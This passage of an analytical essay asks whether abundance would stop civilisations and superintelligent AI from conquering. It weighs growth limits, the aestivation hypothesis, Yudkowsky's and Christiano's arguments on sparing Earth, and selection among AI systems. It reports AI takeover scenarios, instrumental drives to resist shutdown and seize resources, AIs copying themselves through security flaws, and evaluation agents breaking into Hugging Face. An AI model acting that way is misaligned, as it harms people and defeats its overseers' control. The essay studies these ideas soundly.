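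A society can reduce this kind of scarcity by having many separate sources of status, so that a mediocre chess player can also be a celebrated gardener. With enough material, it can also build copies of a famous place, although people who care about the original may not accept a copy. Rank matters mainly among those who compare themselves with one another, and rivalry over it leads to conquest of outsiders only if the group admires conquerors, as many human societies have. An ambitious general in such a society could want a war however much energy it had.

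### How growth uses up plenty

Abundance also depends on how fast a civilisation's demands grow. If humanity's energy use, now about 2 × 10¹³ watts, rose by 2% a year, the number of years until it matched the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts would be

ln(3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10¹³) / ln(1.02) ≈ 1,540

or about as long as has passed since the fall of the western Roman Empire. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, start from a slightly lower figure for present use and get 1,533 years. By their estimate, waste heat from energy production would start to cause serious trouble for Earth's climate within a century, well before energy itself ran short. They also calculate that demand would match the output of the whole Milky Way after 2,729 years. No civilisation could actually do this, because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Galaxy. At 2% growth, demand doubles every 35 years, so a civilisation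 that had just enclosed its own star would need a second one 35 years later and two more 35 years after that.

Expansion cannot keep up with exponentially growing demand for long. If a civilisation spreads in every direction at a fixed speed, after t years it occupies a sphere whose volume is proportional to t³. The volume grows each year by a fraction 3/t, which is 3% in the hundredth year and 0.3% in the thousandth. This fraction is the same at any speed, so faster ships do not help. Demand that grows by 2% a year starts to grow faster than the territory after 150 years, and demand that grows by only 0.01% a year does so after 30,000 years. In a galaxy shaped like ours it would happen sooner, because once the civilisation fills the thickness of the disc it can spread only sideways, and the fraction falls to 2/t.

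A civilisation therefore cannot keep growing at a steady rate and stay abundant. Either it stops growing or it runs short of resources again, which renews its reason to take what its neighbours have. Like Baum and colleagues, Dutil and Dumas expect the long-lived civilisations to be those that learned restraint. They think that most of the others last only a few hundred years, and that the survivors, having stopped growing, feel little pressure to colonise. Their human example is Tikopia, a small Pacific island whose people kept their population at about 1,300 for centuries through infanticide, abortion and a rule that only first-born sons could have children. The islanders also got rid of their pigs, which damaged gardens and ate food people could have eaten.

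Tikopia shows that a society can stop growing, but one island is little evidence that long-lived societies generally do. Its people also stayed within their limits only by enforcing them. Dutil and Dumas conclude from economic models that institutions restricting the use of resources are the only escape from the cycle of growth and collapse. Such institutions might not prevent conquest, since a society could restrict the use of its own resources and still take someone else's.

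### Does efficiency lower demand?

In support of his efficient city-state, Ćirković points out how much energy stars leave unused. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy. The gravitational field of the star's compact remnant, such as a white dwarf or a black hole, holds at least ten times as much. A civilisation that could tap it would have local supplies for an immensely long time and would travel to other stars only by choice. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a typical star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass over its life. A civilisation that could convert all of the mass into energy would get nearly 1,500 times as much as the star would have radiated.

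These savings are large, but growth would soon overtake them. If demand grows 2% a year, a tenfold improvement in efficiency postpones the limit by 116 years, and a 1,500-fold improvement by about 370. Efficiency can replace expansion only if demand stops growing as efficiency improves.

Economists have long doubted that abundance removes the reason to take more. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient use of a resource makes its benefits cheaper, so people use more of it. A modern version, the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate, adds that people spend the money they save on other goods, which also take energy to produce. Dutil and Dumas cite both as reasons to doubt that technology alone can make a civilisation sustainable. These rebound effects vary in size and often cancel only part of the saving, so greater efficiency does not necessarily increase demand.

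Whether greater efficiency weakens the reason to take more also depends on the goal. For the agent with utility R/(R + k), a tenfold improvement works like a tenfold increase in resources, because it now needs only a tenth as much to satisfy its goal halfway, so it gains less from taking more. For an agent whose utility rises in proportion to its resources, the same improvement makes every additional star ten times as valuable. If stars are no harder to seize than before, that agent has a stronger reason to seize them. Ćirković's efficient city-state would therefore be peaceful if its goals were satiable, but otherwise its efficiency would make its neighbours' resources more tempting.

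### Why a patient civilisation might still expand early

Ćirković's later paper with Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong describes a civilisation that is both extremely efficient and expansionist. Their aestivation hypothesis, named after the summer dormancy of some animals, may explain why astronomers see no aliens. Under this hypothesis, early civilisations have already spread across large regions and are now mostly inactive while they wait for the universe to cool.

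The reason to wait comes from a physical limit on computing. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T uses at least

E = k_B T ln 2

of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. A civilisation can avoid most erasures by computing reversibly, but it still has to correct errors. Space is now at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does today. Practical limits would reduce the gain, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it might make sense to start computing much sooner, after about 270 billion years.

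With a multiplier that large, a civilisation with satiable goals would not need to expand. Earth's mass alone would eventually power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. Sandberg and colleagues accept that such civilisations might be common, though they consider staying home risky if expansive civilisations also exist.

A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would expand first and wait afterwards. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so it would lose whatever it did not claim early. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation spreading at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 69,000 times as much mass as a single supercluster of galaxies contains. A patient civilisation would find early expansion more attractive, because it gives full weight to resources it will not use for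 billions of years.

It would also have to protect those resources while it waited. Sandberg and colleagues expect it to leave machines behind to stop invaders and younger civilisations from wasting what it was saving, for example by enforcing a ban on launching self-replicating probes. A young species that evolved inside the region would be forcibly kept from using most of the matter around it. Whether this is conquest depends on who held the matter first, but either way the owner would be interfering with its neighbours despite having far more than it currently needed.

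Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the physical argument for waiting. To erase errors, a computer has to move disorder somewhere else, and Sandberg and colleagues assumed it must go into the background radiation of space. But today's universe is full of objects that could absorb it equally well at any temperature, such as hot bodies next to cold ones. As long as a civilisation can still reach matter that it hasn't taken control of and used up, it therefore has no reason to wait.

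Their correction removes the reason to sleep but gives a civilisation more reason to acquire resources. Once it had exhausted its ordinary supplies, even cold, inert matter would be useful, because it could build insulated containers from that matter, trap some of the background radiation in them and put its disorder there. Bennett and colleagues call the cooling of the universe an additional incentive to control as much of it as possible. They add that the same reasoning applies to any project that uses up order, including galaxy-sized works of art. The two papers differ on when a civilisation with an insatiable goal should spend its resources, but both imply that it should secure them early. While unclaimed matter remains, this is a reason only to expand. After that, it could become a reason for conquest, because inhabited systems contain the same kind of matter.

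### What it would cost to leave Earth its sunlight

A civilisation that wants more could still leave a small inhabited planet alone, since the planet's resources are such a tiny part of the total. Some supporters of rapid AI development have argued that superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more capable than people, would spare Earth because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky begins his reply by calculating how much energy they would give up by doing so. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so an agent that surrounded the Sun with collectors and left a gap for Earth would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy.

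Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, more than 8,000 times what humanity uses but a tiny share of the Sun's output. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to a stranger, but no stranger can expect him to. Yudkowsky's point is that being able to spare something is not a reason to give it away. If an agent capturing the rest of the Sun's light had no interest in anyone on Earth, taking Earth's share too would give it slightly more for everything it did want.

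The builder would probably have to give up more than this to spare Earth. The gap would have to follow Earth around the Sun. If the collectors stayed still and the builder left a whole ring open instead, it would lose about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the light (less than one part in 20,000), roughly 100,000 times as much as with a moving gap. The collectors would also heat Earth, as Peters calculated, so a gap might not be enough without some shielding. But the light lost would still be a tiny fraction even with the open ring, and the argument does not depend on the exact figure.

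One objection is that billionaires, Arnault included, do give money away. Yudkowsky answers that they give it to causes they care about. If Arnault gave away his whole fortune in random gifts of $77, he would make about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of things he could spend $77 on. This seems right, and it defeats the claim that the size of the Solar System is enough to protect Earth. It does not show that a superintelligence would have no interest in Earth, which Yudkowsky argues for separately.

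The argument also needs at least one agent that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky warns against generalising from the many people who seem content with little, because nobody has offered them the universe. He adds that a lazy agent might build a tireless one to do its work, since that could take the least effort. Both points suggest that contentment is fragile, but they don't show that every satiable agent would eventually produce an insatiable one.

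### Could Earth pay for its sunlight?

Another hope is that trade could protect the weaker party. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45.

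Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading and leaves out taking the other country's land. Freedonia saves one hour in 26 by trading with Sylvania, but it might save much more by driving the Sylvanians out and using their fields. Trade protects the weaker party only if what it makes from its resources is worth more to the stronger party than what the stronger party could make from them. Yudkowsky thinks it would be strange if humans could turn sunlight into something worth more to a superintelligence than what it could make from the same sunlight. The law also applies only if both sides' workers go on existing, but people sent many horses to slaughter once cars had made the horses' labour worth less than their hay.

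Seizure has drawbacks that trade does not, such as resistance, damage and the distrust of other trading partners. A weaker party that can make seizure worse for the stronger side in these ways may be safer than this comparison suggests. But its protection then comes from its ability to do harm, or from third parties, rather than from the stronger side's wealth.

### Would slight concern be enough?

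The low value of Earth's sunlight can also be a reason to spare Earth. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argued that an AI indifferent to humanity would destroy it for its resources. In a reply, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. With so little to gain, he argued, a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide the outcome. He put a trillionth of humanity's income at about $100 a year, and said humanity would spend more than that on many causes, such as helping aliens or treating fictional characters well. Carl Shulman agreed with him almost entirely, and added that humans might have some value for trade or science.

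Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%, mainly because AIs might fight one another, kill people while seizing power, or have preferences that conflicted with human survival. He thought it less likely that an AI would kill people simply because it did not care about them at all.

Soares replied that his argument was only about complete indifference. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but expected it to replace humans with a version it liked better. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from If Anyone Builds It, says an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. Nobody knows enough about the psychology of such minds to settle this. Christiano's point still changes what each side has to show. If sparing a planet takes a billionth of an agent's resources, anyone confident that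 it won't be spared must also be confident that the agent's concern is almost exactly zero, or that something else outweighs it.

A reward for sparing people might also come from elsewhere. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their own future could run simulations in which an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward the AIs that behave kindly. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would have a reason to spare people, even if the odds were low. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to its resources would give up Earth's share of the sunlight to avoid a chance of about 1 in 2.2 billion of losing everything. A chance that small is hard to rule out, but so is a similar chance that someone would reward the AI for not sparing them.

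People's treatment of chimpanzees is some evidence that slight concern for others may not be enough to protect them. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that many people care about chimpanzees and try to protect them, yet chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. However, the people who clear the forests are often not the ones who care about the animals, and nobody decides for humanity as a whole. A singleton, a single authority with no rivals, might spare the forests even if it cared no more than the average person does now.

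*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models how much humans would have to contribute to an AI, or how much it would have to care about them, for both to be better off sharing resources. The two sides divide a fixed stock, and humans need some share x of it to be as well off as they were before the AI existed. If the AI does not care about them, a division can leave both sides better off only if the AI's output would fall by more than the fraction x without them. By this rule, a planet that needed a billionth of its star's light would have to contribute more than a billionth of what the star's owner produced. A planet that supplied nothing the owner needed could not make even this small contribution.

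If the AI does care, it gives a weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own output, which is κ for each unit of resources. Suppose it needs nothing from humans and has all the bargaining power. It will then leave them the share x only if

α / (1 − α) ≥ 2.718 κx

If x is a billionth and κ is 1, a weight of about three in a billion is enough, much as Christiano supposed, but if κ is a trillion, the weight has to be above 0.999. Mohseni concludes that as an AI with insatiable goals becomes more capable, the concern it needs approaches perfect alignment with humans.

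This conclusion assumes that the AI's gain from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to the humans' gain. Greater capability might also let people live well on less, so that x falls while κ rises, and the concern required would depend on which changes faster. The numbers also depend on the units used to measure each side's welfare, as Mohseni acknowledges. In this model, abundance can help the weaker party by reducing the share it needs, but it doesn't raise α. If α is zero and the weaker party has nothing to offer, the stronger one has no reason to spare it, even if doing so would take very few resources.

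## Would the drive to dominate outlast biology?

A civilisation with a whole star to itself may still want more, depending on its goals. The motive premise is that evolved drives to dominate and spread disappear once a civilisation is no longer biological. Without this premise, drives that a species evolved under scarcity could persist when resources are plentiful.

### From natural selection to peace

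Ćirković traces the drives to natural selection. A species that spreads into every habitat it can use faces less competition and is less likely to die out, so selection has favoured spreading. It has also favoured animals that raise many young and help their relatives, since relatives share many of their genes. In his view, these tendencies are not inherent in life or intelligence. If evolution had worked mainly through another mechanism, such as the inheritance of traits that parents acquire during their lives, creatures might have behaved quite differently.

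Ćirković then takes Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) as his example of a postbiological society. Its uploaded minds live in virtual cities and have no genes to pass on, no genetic reason to favour relatives and no rival species. No hostile environment weeds out the unfit, and a population of any size can survive. He concludes that the motives natural selection produced would become marginal or disappear in such a society.

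He puts the point more strongly in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, who had predicted perpetual conflict among humanity's descendants in space. He writes that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin "will be transcended", and that suppressing biological imperatives is the essence of postbiological evolution. He asks what the "post" would stand for if the old drives continued.

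"Postbiological" could mean only that minds are made of something different and reproduce differently. A mind can change in both ways and keep its motives. If we reserve the word for minds that have lost their biological motives, the motive premise becomes true by definition. But then we can't use it to predict how a civilisation of uploads or machines would behave, because we would have to find out what they wanted before we could call them postbiological.

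*Diaspora* also fits Ćirković's thesis less well than he suggests. Its uploads send copies of themselves on intergalactic journeys and later merge with the copies that are willing. Ćirković describes them as "expanding freely", so minds without biological motives still expand in his example, though they have no need to take anything from anyone. This picture of expansion without conquest is coherent, but it is not evidence, because Egan decided what his characters would want. Ćirković also sets aside the catastrophe that threatens the whole galaxy in the novel as astrophysically untenable, but a threat of that kind could give even contented minds a reason to compete for safety.

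In his reply to Torres, Ćirković accepts that differing goals and ideologies can also cause conflict, but he doubts that they are always real reasons rather than justifications. He says that critics must show that they are the dominant source of war. That asks too much, because even one motive that is sometimes strong enough to cause conquest would refute the prediction that advanced civilisations will not conquer.

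### Would a love of knowledge need less?

A society that lost its old motives would need new ones to act. Ćirković suggests one candidate, the Intelligence Principle of the historian of science Steven Dick. Dick's working assumption is that the central driving force of cultural evolution is the effort to maintain, improve and perpetuate knowledge and intelligence, and that cultures will improve intelligence as far as they can. Whether this motive would lead to less expansion than a wish for territory depends on how many resources thinking takes.

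A single mind soon stops benefiting from more space. Light takes about eight hours to cross the orbit of Neptune and more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a mind split between the two stars would wait over eight years for one half to answer the other. Ćirković expects efficient civilisations to stay compact for this reason. But the delay limits only the size of each mind. A civilisation could still put separate researchers around a million stars, each working on its own problem and sending home the results. It would also need material for telescopes, particle accelerators and memory. The wish to perpetuate knowledge is another reason to spread, since a library with copies around several stars is harder to destroy.

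As Dick words it, the principle sets no point at which a civilisation knows enough, so it is a goal that can never be met unless there is a limit to what is worth knowing.

A civilisation devoted to knowledge would probably find an inhabited planet more interesting than a dead one. This might protect the inhabitants, but perhaps only until the visitors had recorded every organism and copied every library, because they would then have less to learn from the originals. People have also killed animals that they were curious about and fond of, as John James Audubon did with many of the birds he painted.

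### How a drive can outlive its cause

The weakest step in Ćirković's argument is the inference that the drive to dominate would end when natural selection does. A disposition can outlast the cause that produced it. Natural selection explains why people like sugar, for example, but they kept liking it after it became cheap and started to shorten their lives.

Domestic animals offer a better test, because people have controlled their breeding for thousands of years. The philosopher Maarten Boudry points out in *The Selfish Machine* (2025) that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and bleat when distressed, and that dogs still sometimes bite. Farmers not only sheltered these animals from the wild but also bred from the docile ones, and the instinct for self-preservation still survived.

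A defender of the motive premise could say that a few thousand years is too short for the drive to fade. Traits that no longer help an animal tend to decay, as the eyes of some cave fish have. This happens because mutations damage the genes for the trait and selection no longer removes the damaged versions. Digital minds could check every copy against the original and correct the errors. An unused drive might therefore last far longer in a computer than in a population of animals, unless somebody deliberately removed it.

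An upload that could read and edit its own code might remove its jealousy or ambition more easily than a person can. But it would make that choice with the motives it already had. Someone ashamed of a violent temper might be glad to lose it, while someone who enjoyed power would have a reason to refuse the change, since agents generally have reason to protect their goals. If editing were voluntary, the most domineering minds might be the last to change.

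Uploads are the hardest case for the motive premise. Uploading is meant to preserve a person, so an accurate upload of Genghis Khan would still be interested in power.

The premise is more plausible for machines that engineers build from scratch, because they are not copies of a brain. But their makers can still pass drives on to them. A designer might build in ambition because ambitious machines get more done. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) describes how drives could also be passed on unintentionally. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, learn from enormous collections of human writing, which are full of human values and dispositions. Estep compares this process to the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Ćirković suggests that the same mechanism could produce different behaviour, but here it passes the old behaviour on to a new kind of mind.

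Estep does not think current models have a survival drive of their own. When models reportedly try to preserve themselves, he thinks they are imitating the human behaviour they learned from. The distinction between having a drive and imitating one is reasonable in psychology, but a machine that imitated a conqueror well enough, and had the means, would still take what others held.

### Selection could start again

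Natural selection does not need genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it operates wherever individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents. A society of uploads could meet all three conditions. Its members differ, those who want to copy themselves will leave more copies than those who don't, and a copy resembles its original almost perfectly.

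Suppose one upload in a population of a million likes copying itself, and it and all its copies each make one more copy every year, while nobody else makes any. After 20 years, there are 1,048,576 uploads that like copying themselves, and they outnumber everyone else. They multiply this fast because copying is so easy, which Ćirković mentions as a sign of how little biology matters in *Diaspora*.

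At first, this kind of selection favours minds eager to copy themselves rather than aggressive ones. But every copy needs a computer and energy. Once copies multiply faster than the supply of computers and energy grows, minds willing to take these from others may begin to do better. A society could prevent this by rationing copies, much as the people of Tikopia limited births, but it would need an authority able to enforce the ration.

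Ćirković's reply to Torres relies on a similar process. He compares an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants as many spaceships. The spaceship builder would win any realistic conflict, he argues, and so would be far more likely to leave descendants and fill the universe with its values. He uses this to show that absurd goals would die out, but it also implies that postbiological minds would still compete, and that goals which help an agent win wars and spread would become more common. This undermines the claim that minds without biology would no longer be subject to selection. Selection between whole civilisations could work in the same way.

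### Conway Morris and the predictability of greed

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris expects evolution on other planets to produce beings much like humans. His main evidence is convergence, in which unrelated lineages arrive at the same solution. The University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET so where is he* cites the octopus, whose camera eye works like a human's but evolved independently. *Predicting extraterrestrials* (Conway Morris, 2011) argues that life on Earth is an excellent guide to the molecules, bodies and even intelligence of life elsewhere. Conway Morris thinks science fiction is almost certainly wrong to make aliens repulsively unfamiliar, but may well be right to make them dangerous.

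The Christian Science Monitor's *Study* reports Conway Morris's conclusion that alien biospheres should produce intelligent creatures with advanced technology and an ever-growing need for resources, and that humanity's own history is a reason to be wary of them. He nevertheless thinks it more likely that nobody is out there. Many planetary systems are billions of years older than the Solar System, so if such creatures existed, he would expect humanity's ancestors to have been "best grilled on toast back in the Cambrian", more than 485 million years ago.

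The evidence that evolution repeatedly produces the same trait is much stronger for eyes than for greed. Camera eyes have evolved several times on Earth, but a species that builds telescopes has evolved only once, so there is no second case to compare it with. Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives with similar bodies and brains, yet researchers have documented lethal raiding in chimpanzees and not in bonobos. Biologists also disagree about how much chance shaped the history of life. The review *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* concludes that only data on extraterrestrial life could settle the dispute.

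Conway Morris and Ćirković disagree less than they seem to, because they are describing different stages. Ćirković could accept that every technological species starts out acquisitive and still expect it to change once it gives up biology. If drives survive that transition, Conway Morris's argument becomes much more worrying, because most civilisations would, if he is right, have the same unpleasant drives to pass on. If he is wrong and evolution is largely a matter of chance, civilisations would inherit a wider range of temperaments, some milder than the human one and some worse.

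### Would aggressive societies destroy themselves first?

The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman offered a reason for optimism that applies even to civilisations that remain biological. In *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983), they suggested that any society able to spread through the Galaxy will first acquire weapons powerful enough to destroy itself. Societies that cannot control their aggression will use these weapons and disappear long before they have settled many stars, so those that survive will have learned to live with others. Baum and colleagues similarly suggest that long-lived civilisations may have outgrown aggression.

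How many aggressive societies the filter removes depends on the level of risk and how long it lasts. Suppose a society needs 500 years after developing such weapons to establish settlements that could survive the loss of its home planet. If an aggressive society has a 1% chance of destroying itself each year, the chance that it lasts 500 years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chance is about 61%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, but even at the higher risk, about 66 of every 10,000 aggressive societies would survive. Ćirković has a similar doubt about explanations that rely on nuclear war or natural disasters wiping out civilisations. The Galaxy has so many habitable places that it is unclear whether any of these disasters would destroy every civilisation.

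A society could also pass through the filter without being peaceful, because the filter removes only those whose members fight one another with weapons that can kill them all. If one ruler had conquered a whole species before anyone built such weapons, that species would have no rivals left at home to fight and could survive still inclined to conquest. So could a society that avoided war with its equals while attacking weaker societies. Nuclear-armed states have behaved roughly this way, avoiding full-scale war with one another but invading countries without nuclear weapons.

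In the same Christian Science Monitor article, the psychologist Albert Harrison expects acquisitive civilisations to collapse or to meet coalitions that keep them in check. A coalition can do this only if its members are close enough to help one another and roughly as strong as the aggressor. It would not help a young civilisation that met the aggressor alone.

### Will competition breed selfish machines?

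The most careful recent discussion of whether domination needs an evolutionary history is about artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers have long defended a version of the motive premise. Boudry quotes the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who argues that machines did not go through natural selection and so had no need to develop a survival instinct. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that machines are going through it now. AI systems vary, developers copy features of successful systems into new ones, and companies and armies drop systems that perform badly, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Natural selection usually favours selfishness, and the conditions under which altruism evolves are unlikely to hold between humans and much more capable machines. Hendrycks therefore expects competition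 to produce AIs that deceive people and seek power.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes make small differences to success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals in the wild are close to the fully Darwinian end. Empires are a marginal case because, although strong ones grow at the expense of weak ones, they have no clear offspring. AI systems are also marginal because developers borrow freely from competitors and often make large design changes all at once.

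Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is whether anyone directs the selection. Blind selection favours whatever helps an individual survive and reproduce, and an instinct for self-preservation almost always does. Breeders can select for other traits. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet people have bred many of them to be meek and have killed the ones that attacked humans. Biologists usually call a population domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. AI systems meet that criterion, since developers built GPT-5 to succeed GPT-4 and the models did not compete in the wild.

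Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone can see when an aircraft crashes, but a buyer may not be able to tell how an AI system is disposed to behave. They acknowledge that AI is more opaque than earlier technologies, but point out that farmers bred animals and crops for millennia without understanding genes, sometimes with bad results such as poisonous potatoes.

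Another objection is that a selfish machine might understand how people were selecting it and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that the objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. They are right about a machine that starts without selfish dispositions, but an upload, or a machine that had absorbed human dispositions from human writing, would already have some to hide.

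In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar line between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They are less confident that breeding will stay safe. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which had little effect on whether people could control them, but developers select AI for intelligence, and humans have stayed in control because of their superior intelligence. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill does not automatically bring a wish to dominate, but it shows little about machines that act in the wider world, because a chess program can only choose moves.

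Both sides agree that machines which reproduced without supervision could evolve to be dangerous. In Tierra, a digital environment in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites. The two sides disagree about how close AI is to escaping supervision in this way. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to copy themselves to other machines. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities, but warn that the abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry also thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, but he expects an arms race with defenders, like the long one over computer viruses, rather than a final victory for the machines.

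Intelligence does not by itself bring a drive to dominate, which is the important result for the motive premise. Boudry and Friederich make a good case that minds shaped by foresighted breeders need not have this drive, even if the breeders compete with one another. A peaceful machine civilisation is therefore possible, and so is a society of uploads that controls its own copying and prevents blind selection from starting again.

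But on their argument, how the machines behave depends on what the breeders want. They stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed obedient machines for killing. A species that wanted an empire could do the same, and its machines would conquer out of obedience, without any drive to dominate. Any alien machines would also trace back to makers shaped by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich consider it plausible that aliens would share human vices unless they had completely left their evolutionary origins behind, as Ćirković assumes they would.

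Their paper also excludes the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek power and resources. Boudry rejects that argument in *What Does AI Want?*, where he contrasts the persistent drives of evolved creatures with the narrow targets of programmed systems. He expects such systems to sit idle until somebody gives them a task.

AI systems with only a task to complete have still taken control of other people's property. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commenter on Boudry's essay took the break-in as evidence that an AI can act against people without malice if it is very good at pursuing a given path. By Boudry and Friederich's criterion, these systems were domesticated, because people had controlled every stage of their development.

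## Reasons to acquire resources that need no evolved drive

A civilisation could also conquer without malice, in pursuit of some other goal. Energy and matter are useful for almost any project, so it might want its neighbours' resources whatever its goal. This is the main objection to the no-other-reason premise, which holds that a civilisation without scarcity or evolved drives has no sufficient reason to conquer. If the objection succeeds, it applies even to machines that evolution never shaped and to uploads that have edited out their ambition.

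### Useful for almost any goal

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a convergent instrumental goal is something useful for reaching many different final goals. For example, someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to own racehorses both have a reason to want money.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. By "drive" he means only a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Such tendencies come from reasoning about means and ends, so they could appear in a machine with no evolutionary history. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), published by his company Self-Aware Systems, he gives the example of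 a chess robot. He argues that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. These actions would serve its goal, since it can't play chess while switched off and would play better with more computers.

The usual name for the idea, instrumental convergence, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The convergent goals he lists are survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He accepts that people often accumulate wealth to gain status, mates and influence, but argues that a mind without these social motives would still have reason to acquire more than the computers it needed to run on. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it valued, including new lives,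 backup copies of itself or stronger defences.

Expansion might also take very few resources to start. A civilisation that could build one self-replicating probe could in principle settle much of the observable universe by launching it, so even slight gains might justify the launch. Bostrom adds that an agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant resources to plan better for that planet and defend it.

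An impatient civilisation could still have reason to launch probes that return resources quickly. If it discounted the future by 1% a year, it would value resources a thousand years ahead at about 1/21,000 of their worth at the time. Bostrom replies that it would discount the resources used for future probes in the same way. If a probe launched in a thousand years soon returned twice the resources it used, that would still be a twofold return from today's point of view. This argument works for short hops at the frontier, where the return comes soon after launch, but not for resources that have to travel a long way home. To justify a launch, resources that arrived a thousand years later would have to be worth about 21,000 times those it used.

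So far this is an argument for expansion. Bostrom assumes a universe without other intelligent life, and mainly considers a singleton, which has no rivals. He says that the possibility of other superintelligent agents complicates the reasons in ways that nobody fully understands. He discusses conflict only at the end of the paper, using the example of an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. Such an agent might cooperate with humanity as long as cooperation produced more digits, but it would turn on humanity once it expected to calculate more by destroying us.

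### Would a more intelligent civilisation have better goals?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a very intelligent agent could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. This is his answer to the objection that a civilisation clever enough to cross interstellar space would be too wise to turn its neighbours into computers for calculating pi.

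The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The main support for the thesis is the view, which goes back to David Hume, that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. On this view, even an agent that knew everything about the suffering it caused would not act on that knowledge unless it also had some desire to prevent the suffering.

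Many philosophers reject Hume's view and think that a fully rational agent would respond to moral facts. Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis could hold even if they are right, because an agent might plan very well and still lack whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man's indifference to that pain may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

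The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which are common. If it is true, great intelligence doesn't guarantee peaceful goals, but that is no reason to expect warlike ones. Bostrom expects aliens to be less strange than machines, because evolution would probably have given them some concern for food, injury and offspring. A social species might also feel loyalty to its group and resent free-riders.

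### Taking from a region it does not care about

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to test such claims.

The model divides the universe into n regions. At each step, an agent chooses an action in every region, and its choice of actions depends on the resources it commits there. Some actions produce more resources than they use. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the final states of the regions:

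U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

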